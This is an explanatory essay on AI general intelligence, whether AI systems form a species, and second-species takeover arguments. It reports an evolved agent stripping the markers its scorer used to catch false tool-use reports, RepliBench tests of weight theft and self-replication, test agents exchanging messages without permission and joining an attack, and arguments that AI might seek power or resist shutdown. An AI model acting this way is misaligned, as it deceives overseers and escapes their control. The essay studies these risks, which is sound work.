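Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran this analysis on language models instead of people. On five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, a single factor captured 90% of the variation among 19 models. If all five tests had the same correlation *r* with one another, the first factor's share would be (1 + 4*r*) ÷ 5. That share would be 20% if the tests were completely unrelated (*r* = 0) and 90% if *r* were 0.875, a very strong correlation. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found a common factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks.

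Language models, then, have a general factor in the statistical sense, and it looks stronger than the human one. There are several reasons not to conclude from this that they have general intelligence, or that they have more of it with each release.

Models improve over time across many kinds of tasks, which by itself makes their scores on different benchmarks correlate. In the same way, newer cars have both better brakes and better radios, so the quality of the two correlates even though neither improves the other. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. The date therefore doesn't explain all of the correlation, but the money spent on training might explain the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac's finding that models' scores correlate closely with the computing power used to train them. The models also learn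 from overlapping collections of text, and their developers try to do well on the same well-known benchmarks.

Even in people, psychologists disagree about what the factor is. Some think it is a real property of the mind, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others, following Godfrey Thomson's 1916 argument, think that each test draws on many small abilities and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. On that view, *g* is a useful summary, like an index of share prices, and causes nothing. Ilić and Gignac concluded that "achievement" described what the models they tested had in common better than "intelligence" did. The factor they identified resembled accumulated knowledge, and they found little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

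A common factor also describes only how models differ from one another. If every model scores zero on storing long-term memories, that ability adds nothing to any correlation, and the analysis will miss it. The 90% figure is therefore compatible with all the models lacking major abilities that people have.

Krakauer thinks the factor may already be weakening. It accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four released after September 2024, when companies began selling models trained to reason at length before answering. Those models were especially good at hard mathematics and science, but less exceptional at recalling knowledge. Krakauer accepts that four models are far too few to establish that the factor is weakening.

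The research organisation Epoch AI relies on the same pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, fitted to the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests, which is useful because new benchmarks replace old ones that have become too easy. Epoch puts GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. The units are arbitrary, and no point on the scale marks human ability. Epoch builds the index by assuming a single dimension, so the index's steady rise can't show that a single ability is growing.

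### Learning something new

Chollet's objection to inferring intelligence from chess also applies to long lists of tests. If developers can train a system to do one task well by giving it enough practice, they can do the same for fifty tasks. He therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two students reach the same mark, the one who needed ten lessons has shown more intelligence than the one who needed a thousand.

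His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is an attempt to test this. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people, so pressing every button until something works scores very low.

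When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. According to Forrester, the model wrote its own code libraries during play to help with unfamiliar games.

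Astra also scored 99.9% on the same test on the same day. The scores differ because the two runs used different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, passes it the state of the board and carries out its moves. A long game produces more information than a model can use well at once, so some of it has to be selected. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's model the same way. Its second harness lets a model use its own developer's features for managing that information, in this case OpenAI's.

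The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other models, while the 99.9% figure is closer to what someone could get from the whole product. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, because that is what people will use, but they recognise a problem with this approach. Counting help from tools as intelligence is like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because somebody handed them a calculator. Their partial remedy is to give the people in the comparison the same tools.

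Either result is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have seen, because Astra learned games that were new to it. It is weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's full sense. Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorising them, but the model may still have played thousands of similar games in training, which a person doesn't need to do. Astra also loses what it learned when the run ends, as Forrester points out, whereas a person still knows how to play the next day.

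### How long a job a system can finish

Real work is seldom a series of separate questions, so METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a system can complete by itself. Kwa, West and colleagues described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people doing them. They then ran each model on the same tasks and fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its chance of success is 50%. The model itself may finish such a task much sooner.

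GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, reached about an hour, and GPT-5 about three and a half hours. In May 2026, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. The rise is one of the clearest signs of progress towards generality, since a long job requires a system to plan, notice its own mistakes and recover from them.

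A success rate of 50% is also lower than most employers would accept. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability, but only about 15 minutes at 80%. Cutting the length of a task to a quarter thus raised the odds of success from even to four to one. If the odds kept rising in proportion as tasks got shorter, a 99% success rate would require tasks of about 36 seconds. That figure is a rough extrapolation well beyond the data, but a model with a one-hour horizon was still far from reliable enough to be trusted with an hour-long job.

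METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most work, and a program can usually check the answers. A system that completes a two-day programming task might fail at a ten-minute task that depends on knowing a particular client.

### Uneven ability

Current AI systems are usually described as "jagged" because they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find no harder. Human abilities are uneven too, but less so. Anyone who can do research mathematics can almost certainly remember what they talked about yesterday, whereas GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. So it is unsafe to assume that an AI's untested abilities roughly match its tested ones, as an examiner does when judging a student from a few papers.

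One explanation for AI's uneven abilities, proposed in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), is that AI improves quickly where training data and ways of measuring success are plentiful, and stalls where they are scarce. The internet contains a vast number of worked mathematical problems and computer programs, but the thoughts and feelings behind what people do mostly go unrecorded. If this is right, developers can close the gaps by collecting what is missing. But each gap may need its own effort, which we would not expect of a general intelligence.

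Developers can also work around a gap. A model without long-term memory can reread its notes or a whole body of code each time it starts, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. This seems to conflict with the principle, defended by Morris and colleagues, that only what a system can do should count, not how it does it. People keep notes too, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. The stronger objection is practical. Hendrycks and colleagues think rereading is expensive and will fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. If systems with good notes can do such jobs, this objection is much weaker.

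In *Do we already have AGI?*, the commentator Benjamin Todd uses a more everyday standard. On one common definition, AGI has arrived when an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and Todd says that is clearly not yet true. He also considers the reply that the raw intelligence already exists and only the surrounding software is missing. He thinks some of the gaps are in raw skill, and that if the software is hard to build and nobody has built it, AGI doesn't exist yet. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 give the reply more support than it had before, because better software closed almost all of the remaining gap on that test.

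### Do the tests measure what they claim to?

There are good reasons not to take the benchmark results discussed so far at face value. A model may have seen the questions, or close copies of them, in its training data, in which case a high score reflects little besides memory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions to see whether the score drops. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of such contamination across widely used tests, and add that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release.

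Even a clean benchmark may not measure the ability it is named for. A multiple-choice medical exam tests only part of what a doctor does, and a reasoning puzzle may have a shortcut that requires no reasoning. Bean and colleagues' *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts, found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. Without such a test, readers can't tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

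These problems tend to make AI look better than it is, but the choice of questions can also make it look worse. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam appeared in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 model 8%. Those scores were low by design, so they revealed little about how the models compared with people.

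A more direct check is to give AI systems real work and have experts judge it. Kirgis and colleagues did this on a small scale in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, which would have been surprising a few years earlier, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Although two cases can't settle much, they suggest that agents can do the part of research that has many benchmarks without producing results that experts accept.

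## In what sense could AI systems be a species?

Biologists define species by where organisms come from, what they inherit and which others they can breed with. Intelligence isn't one of the criteria, so benchmark scores can't show that AI systems are a species. The best-known people who describe AI as a species mostly use the word more loosely.

### What Hinton and Suleyman mean

*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton's phrase to The Guardian, in English, was "alien beings". The Bulgarian news site Fakti quotes him as saying "beings of another species", but that looks like a translation of the same remark. He had been talking this way for some time. *Are we creating alien beings?* (Digital Watch, 2025) summarises a public interview he gave in July 2025. In *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (RNZ, 2025), he says his greatest fear is that "digital beings"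 may turn out to be a better form of intelligence than people.

Hinton doesn't always stress how strange AI systems are. In Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, from June 2026, he speaks of non-biological things that are "other beings like us". He seems to mean that AI systems resemble people in having minds, but are alien in what they are made of and how they came about. According to Lichtenberg, he expects their arrival to hurt human pride as Copernicus and Darwin did, and thinks there is nothing about people "that the AIs won't get in the end". Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that in November 2026 Hinton complained that people were putting far too little effort into working out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligent AI. His claim is about humans and AI living alongside each other, and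 has little to do with biology.

In a TED talk in April 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft's AI division, proposed thinking of AI as "a new digital species". Microsoft AI's *What is AI anyway?* calls this an "unignorable metaphor". Suleyman asked the audience not to take the phrase too literally, but he used it because "tool" seemed too limited a word for systems that talk, remember, make simple plans and can act by themselves. McKay's *AI as a "New Digital Species"* describes the framing as evocative but "likely premature".

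Suleyman has since begun to worry about people who seriously believe something similar. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he argues that companies will soon be able to build AI that seems conscious, but shouldn't. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he recommends building AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI" and never claims to suffer or to want a life of its own. Otherwise, Suleyman fears, many people will campaign for AI rights and even AI citizenship.

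The two positions are compatible, since he offered the species as a metaphor and now objects to products that behave as if it were true. But people who hear the head of Microsoft AI call AI a new digital species may reasonably wonder whether it has rights, so the metaphor works against his later advice.

### Marcus's reply

In *New interview with Geoff Hinton*, Gary Marcus argues that Hinton mistakes a language model's imitation of feelings for real feelings. Marcus had recently made the same argument against the biologist Richard Dawkins. A language model learns to predict what people write, so it produces similar text, including sentences about its own feelings. Marcus thinks these sentences are mimicry and don't report anything happening inside the model. Two systems can produce similar outputs in very different ways, so the outputs alone can't show how they were produced.

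That part of the reply is sound, but Marcus is less convincing when he adds that a language model "effectively memorizes the entire internet" while a human builds a mental model through experience. Meta trained the smaller version of its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 60 terabytes of text. The finished model takes up about 16 gigabytes, nearly four thousand times less. It can reproduce some passages word for word, but it is too small to store most of its training text, so it must have learned patterns that make storing the rest unnecessary. Companies now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which goes beyond imitating human writing.

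Even if Marcus is right on every point, AI systems could still be a species. Yeast builds no mental model of the world either.

Whether AI is conscious is a separate question from whether it is a species, for the same reason. The English oak is a species, though it presumably feels nothing, and a single conscious machine that left no descendants wouldn't be one. Experts disagree about whether AI is conscious. Hinton told Big Technology that he believes today's models already are, partly because researchers describe them as "aware" that someone is testing them. According to IBTimes UK in *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught*, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi wrote in a Nature commentary in October 2026 that no AI system yet built is conscious, and that being intelligent is not enough to show that a system experiences anything. Suleyman (2025),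 in *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, calls the debate a distraction from the effects of AI that merely seems conscious. The answer would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat these systems, but a system can cause harm without feeling anything.

### The biological meaning of the word

Most biology students learn the definition of a species that the ornithologist Ernst Mayr proposed in 1942. Under this definition, a species is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another in nature but not with members of other such groups. Horses and donkeys count as two species because their offspring, mules, are almost always sterile.

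The closest AI models come to breeding is merging, in which an engineer combines the weights of two or more models. (Weights are the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns.) Wortsman and colleagues found in 2022 that averaging the weights of several modified versions of one model often gave a better model than any of them. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged a Japanese-language model with models specialised in mathematics, all modified versions of the same French model, and got one that could solve mathematical problems in Japanese. Simple averaging usually fails for models trained separately from scratch, because weights in the same position do different jobs in each network.

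If merging models counts as breeding, then each original model and its modified versions form a species, and "AI" is a much larger group, comparable to "animals". The analogy is loose, but it suggests that if AI systems are species at all, there are many of them rather than one.

Mayr's definition doesn't work for bacteria either, or for anything else that reproduces asexually, and biologists have proposed more than twenty alternatives. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson defined a species as a lineage that evolves separately from others and has its own role and tendencies. The GPT and Claude families more or less fit this definition. So does the Volkswagen Golf, which has gone through eight generations since 1974, each recognisably descended from the one before, but nobody calls it a species, because cars don't reproduce. The case for calling a lineage of AI models a species would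 be stronger if the models reproduced and evolved.

### Whether AI systems evolve

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: the members of a population must vary, they must pass their differences on to their descendants at least in part, and those differences must affect how many descendants they leave. These conditions don't require genes or cells, so they can apply to software as well as animals.

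| | Wolves | Sheep | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes to the next generation | Genes | Genes | Weights, designs, training data and text written by older models |
| Who makes the copies | The wolves | The sheep, when farmers let them | Companies, and people who download open models |
| Where differences come from | Mutation and mating | Mutation, and matings that farmers arrange | Changes that engineers make on purpose, plus some chance |
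| What decides which kinds spread | Survival and success in mating | Mostly the farmer | Developers' and customers' choices |

Language models loosely meet all three conditions, but running copies of a model is different from building a new one. If a company runs a million copies of a chatbot, the copies are identical, so there are no differences for selection to act on. Differences appear when somebody builds a new model, which for the leading models often means training from scratch. The new model then inherits its predecessor's general design, much of its training text and often a good deal of text that the predecessor wrote.

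Training one AI model on text written by another can pass on unintended traits, which is something like heredity. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different base models, so there is also something like a species barrier.

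Open models, which anyone can download and modify, have family trees. In 2025, Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on the Hugging Face website, comparing the descriptions published with them. Models in the same family resembled one another, but two models derived from the same parent tended to be more like each other than like the parent. This makes sense if many people change the same model in the same way for the same reasons. Random mutation wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would change siblings in different ways.

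Training differs from evolution, though people often compare them. It gradually adjusts a single network to reduce its errors, without a population in which some members leave more descendants than others. But some researchers do evolve AI agents. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues began with one programming agent and had it rewrite its own code, though not the language model inside it. They tested each new version and kept the working ones as possible parents of further versions. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real programming problems, up from 20% at the start.

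The same project also showed how such a process can go wrong. The researchers tried to evolve agents that would stop falsely reporting that they had used tools. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect these false reports. The process kept whatever scored well, including changes nobody had asked for.

### Copies that share what they learn

Hinton left Google in May 2023 partly because he had changed his mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Much of the change concerned how neural networks can be copied. A person's knowledge lies in the connections of one brain and dies with it, whereas a neural network's knowledge lies in weights that work equally well on any suitable computer. Many copies can therefore run at once, learn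 from different material and combine the results.

Suppose N copies begin with the same weights, and each reads a different batch of text. Each copy works out a list of small changes to the weights that would have made it better at predicting its own batch. Call these lists c₁ to c_N. The computers average them and give every copy the result:

new weights = old weights + (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) ÷ N

All the copies then start the next round with identical weights. With a thousand copies, each one learns from a thousand batches but processes only one. Companies routinely train large models this way.

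Animals cannot share knowledge the way copies of an AI model can. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and the student has to rebuild it in a brain with different connections. Hinton estimates that a typical sentence carries about a hundred bits of information, whereas copies of a model with a trillion weights can exchange trillions of bits in one round. He regards this as a major reason to think that digital intelligence may be better than biological intelligence.

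The advantage has limits at present. The method works only between copies that have the same design and stay synchronized, so GPT and Claude can't pool their weights. Companies also normally fix a chatbot's weights before they sell it, so what one copy works out in a conversation doesn't reach the others unless the company trains the model again. Agents can leave each other written notes, but people can do that too.

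Weight sharing also makes "species" a slightly odd word for what Hinton has in mind, because the members of a species are separate individuals who compete for food and mates. A thousand copies that merge their experience every few seconds are more like the cells of one body.

### Whether selection would make AI selfish

Hinton says humans evolved to be loyal to their own group and cruel to outsiders because their ape ancestors lived in bands that fought one another for millions of years. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton sees the race between AI companies as a similar contest, which rewards the smartest system and will probably lead to beings that "aren't nice" to people.

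Dan Hendrycks, who later led the work on the ten-ability score for AGI, made the argument in detail in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI will meet Lewontin's conditions because many developers will build different systems, new systems will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread more than others. He also argues that companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will tend to beat more cautious rivals. The systems that spread will then be those good at getting people to keep and copy them, and these might include systems that deceive people, gain influence or are hard to switch off.

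Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish" in the sense that biologists call genes selfish. A trait is selfish in this sense if it spreads at others' expense, whether or not the system has selfish feelings. Among animals, kinship and the exchange of favours limit selfishness. Hendrycks doubts that either would protect people, since AI systems are not our relatives and may eventually have little to gain from us.

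Some invented numbers show why he worries about speed. Suppose 1% of AI systems have a trait that gets them copied 10% more often than the rest in each generation. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time:

(1 ÷ 99) × 1.1ⁿ = 1, which gives n ≈ 48

After about 48 generations, half of all systems have the trait. That takes 1,200 years if a generation lasts 25 years, as in humans, but only 12 years if it lasts three months. The calculation assumes that the trait gets a system copied more often. The main dispute is whether selfish traits would have that effect.

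The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think they generally wouldn't. In *The selfish machine?* (2024), they accept that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they compare its development to the domestication of animals. Wolves had to look after themselves, whereas dogs descend from animals that people chose to keep, mostly the friendly ones. Customers want AI that does as they ask, so a competitive market could favour obedience. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it would be gravely dangerous for AI systems to "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

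The comparison with dogs is persuasive for today's systems, but breeders don't always get what they want. Bulldogs have trouble breathing because people bred them for flat faces. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. The company said it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. When it replaced GPT-4o that August, many users were so upset that it brought the model back for paying subscribers within days. Their attachment kept the model running for about six more months, but the decision was still OpenAI's, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

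The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, working with the AI researcher Luc Steels, published a paper in 2026 on "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components and ways of learning can evolve. They see it as a possible major transition in evolution, a term Szathmáry helped establish for changes such as the joining of single cells into animals. Their chief concern is that humans could lose control over how these systems reproduce. Antibiotic resistance gives some reason to share this concern, because every widely used antibiotic has favoured the bacteria that can survive it. If developers discarded every AI system that failed a safety test and built on those that passed, they could similarly favour systems that are good at passing the test but unsafe, along with systems that are safe.

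Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, also evolutionary biologists, asked in 2025 whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. One precedent is the origin of mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside another cell, and over time neither partner could reproduce alone. People already supply AI with electricity and chips and make copies of it, and software has begun to influence whom people meet and marry. But selection can act on a partnership only if the partners pass it on together, as a cell passes on its mitochondria when it divides, and children don't inherit their parents' chatbots. The proposal is speculation about the distant future, in which AI would be part of us rather than a rival species.

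### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

Whether AI systems could be a species depends largely on whether they can copy themselves, which researchers can test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a set of tests called RepliBench in April 2025. RepliBench divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's weights, getting a copy to run on another computer, and keeping it running. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups, under controlled conditions.

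Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That fell to 9 of the 20 when the researchers used only the hardest version of each task. The models could rent computers online and write programs that spread themselves, but the models had trouble passing the identity checks that cloud companies require and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the five models was a credible threat, but that models could soon gain the abilities they still lacked.

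By December 2025 the institute had reported success rates above 60% for two newer models. It had seen no model try to replicate without instructions, and thought any attempt would probably fail outside the laboratory. Models have improved greatly since then, so the results are weak evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 could do.

Size makes it harder for an AI model to spread by copying itself. A computer virus can be tiny and run on almost anything, but the open model DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 700 gigabytes and usually needs a server with eight expensive chips. An agent can spread more easily by starting more agents that all use the same model over the internet. If the company that runs the model notices, it can cut them all off at once.

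In August 2026 METR reported that agents in OpenAI's July cybersecurity test, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged messages and files without permission, and that many of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Such cooperation doesn't show that the agents can reproduce, as a species must.

For now, people make nearly all the copies that matter and decide which models to build on. If AI systems are evolving, they are evolving as farm animals do, through human selection. Giving agents money, computers and permission to modify their successors could change that, even if the systems became no more intelligent. Whether they would then gain the kind of power that humans have over gorillas is a separate question.

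### AI as a cultural technology

Others think both sides of this argument start from the wrong comparison. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, March 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compare language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all inventions that let people use what other people know.

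A market condenses what thousands of people know into prices. In an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, a tin mine closes and the price of tin rises, so manufacturers all over the world use less tin without needing to know about the mine. A bureaucracy sorts millions of different lives into categories on forms, which loses most of the detail but makes a large state possible. A language model condenses a vast amount of human writing into its weights, so someone who asks it how to repair a gutter benefits from what many people have written about gutters. On this account, the intelligence in the answer came from those people. Gopnik had earlier said that asking whether such a model is intelligent is like asking whether a university's library is.

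This view explains why a model can write well about a subject and still invent a reference, which is puzzling if one thinks of the model as a mind. The model condenses text, which is different from checking it against the world. The view also leads to different worries. Print brought pamphlets full of lies as well as science, and societies developed editors, libel laws and peer review to cope. Farrell and colleagues want the same kind of attention given to who profits from AI, whether the people whose writing it uses get anything in return, and whether culture becomes more uniform when everyone consults the same few models. Their view has much in common with the idea of AI as a normal technology, but it is more specific about which earlier technologies AI resembles.

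Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. They could use a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot, which has a round base; or a stove, which wouldn't help. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and chose it more often than the models did. The researchers argued in 2023 that the models were good at passing on what people had already said but weaker at finding something new.

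The account fits the chatbots of 2023 better than it fits today's agents. Agents do things that a library doesn't, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trial and error, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, or breaking into another company's computers. Farrell and colleagues could answer that markets and bureaucracies also do things that nobody in them intended. Farrell and Shalizi wrote in The Economist in 2023 that such institutions are vast, inhuman monsters of a sort, and that people have lived with them for centuries. So even if AI is a cultural technology, it may not be safe.

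It doesn't rule out evolution either. Languages vary, pass from one generation to the next and compete for speakers, and linguists draw family trees of them much like those of animals. Italian and Spanish both descend from Latin, for example, though languages have no drive to survive.

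## Would smarter AI systems gain the power that humans have over other animals?

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but they now survive only where people leave them enough forest and keep poachers away. Their ancestors also gave rise, about ten million years ago, to the line that led to humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the gorilla problem after them in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In the definition that AI Impacts quotes, Russell asks whether people can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Gorillas still exist but have no say in what happens to them, so the problem covers any loss of human control, with extinction as the worst case.

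In his 2024 essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the second species argument to two claims, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He finds the argument useful for prompting intuitions but calls it "very far from airtight". One gap is that it assumes AGIs would be more powerful than humans, so it gives no reason to believe this to someone who doubts that smarter machines would be more powerful.

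### The argument in four premises

Richard Ngo supplies the missing steps in the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He claims there is a significant chance that all four of his premises will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

| Premise | What it concerns | Ngo's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans | Ability | The systems will be much better at using general mental skills to understand the world |
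| 2. The systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals | Goals | Many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals, and some goals will grow in scope |
| 3. Their goals will conflict with ours | Goals | Human wishes are complicated, and developers' tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate |
| 4. They will gain control of humanity's future | Control | They will have superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination |

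Ngo is most confident in the first premise, which is about ability, followed by the fourth, the third and finally the second, which is about goals. He judges each premise on the assumption that the ones before it in the argument are true. He admits that he may be thinking of AI systems too much as if they were people. But he still thinks motives have to be considered, because humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as intelligence, and an equally intelligent system without that drive might do very little.

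The first premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2020. Katja Grace of AI Impacts nevertheless raises two doubts about it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). The first is that some tasks leave no room for improvement. No machine can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, for example. She guesses that most tasks that matter leave plenty of room, but says nobody has established this. Her second doubt comes from comparing AI agents with people who have AI tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor also do. An agent would have a clear advantage in anything fast, such as a cyberattack, because a person has to stop to use the tool. That delay hardly matters for a large decision that takes months.

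### Whether AI systems would want power

The main objection to the second premise is that a highly intelligent AI system could still have no large-scale goals. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game won't spend that time building a fortune. Grace points out that people seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so companies have little reason to train AI systems with goals that distant.

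The usual reply is that power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that highly intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over humans. For example, a system that runs a factory could meet its targets more reliably with a bigger budget, more permissions and nobody able to switch it off. It could therefore have a reason to seek these things even if it didn't value them for their own sake.

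Several researchers have tried to prove a version of this mathematically. In a toy example, a system can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of nine others. If we pick its goal at random, so that each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on nine times out of ten.

The philosopher David Thorstad sets out five challenges to recent theorems of this kind in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The toy example is also weak evidence about real systems, for two reasons. Developers don't pick goals at random, and wanting to stay switched on is very different from wanting to rule the world, just as most employees want to keep their jobs but few try to take over the company.

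One objection to the third premise is that people design AI, whereas gorillas did not design humans. Carlsmith, who compares AI to an alien landing, concedes that in this case "we get to build the aliens". Developers choose what a system learns from, test it before release and can discard it if they dislike the result.

However, they reward behaviour and hope that the system acquires the goals they had in mind, rather than writing those goals line by line. Grace is fairly optimistic about this, and thinks AI could learn human values about as well as it has learned faces. Some people expect an AI to learn nearly all of our values but miss one, with terrible results. She compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose, a mistake that programs trained on thousands of photographs hardly ever make.

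It is a good argument, but nobody can yet check a system's goals by looking at them, as anyone can with a picture of a face. Developers have to judge the goals from the system's behaviour, and Grace acknowledges that a system with bad goals might behave well whenever it thought someone was testing it.

### Brains or culture

The fourth premise, that superior intelligence would bring control, depends heavily on the example of one species, humans. Among other animals, intelligence and dominance aren't obviously related. AI Impacts notes that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but don't clearly dominate them. Many researchers also think human success has more to do with culture than with individual brains.

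Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed this explanation in the 1980s, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich popularised it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). People copy techniques from one another, including ones they don't understand, and each generation adds a little to what it inherits, so a society accumulates knowledge that no member could have worked out alone. Henrich gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived well there, partly on a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills also ate nardoo but didn't prepare it properly, and they died. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

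Experiments also support the idea. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about objects, quantities and causes, but they were far better at learning a solution by watching someone demonstrate it.

History also supports this. Humans have had brains about as large as ours for some 300,000 years, but for nearly all of that time they were few in number and posed little threat to gorillas. Their power grew enormously in the last few thousand years, while their brains hardly changed.

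Grace imagines a genius, Alice, in the Stone Age and an average person, Bob, in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace concludes that an AI as smart as one human, left to itself, would probably do about as well as Alice.

But an AI wouldn't be left to itself, because it can read much of what humanity has written. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing that knowledge and at working together. Some knowledge isn't in any text, such as the habits of a good workshop or the design decisions built into a factory, and AI systems would have to acquire it as people do, by taking part. The cultural explanation is therefore a strong argument against fearing a lone genius machine, but a much weaker one against fearing a large population of AI systems that share what they learn. In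 one respect it makes such a population more worrying, because sharing knowledge is what made humans powerful.

### A million copies

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has trained a model can usually afford to run many. Ngo expects copying to be important in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a system that can do a skilled person's job, and each copy works ten times as fast as a person:

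1,000,000 copies × 10 = 10,000,000 workers

Copies don't sleep either. If they worked all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, they would do the work of 42 million people. According to UNESCO, the world had about nine million full-time researchers in 2018.

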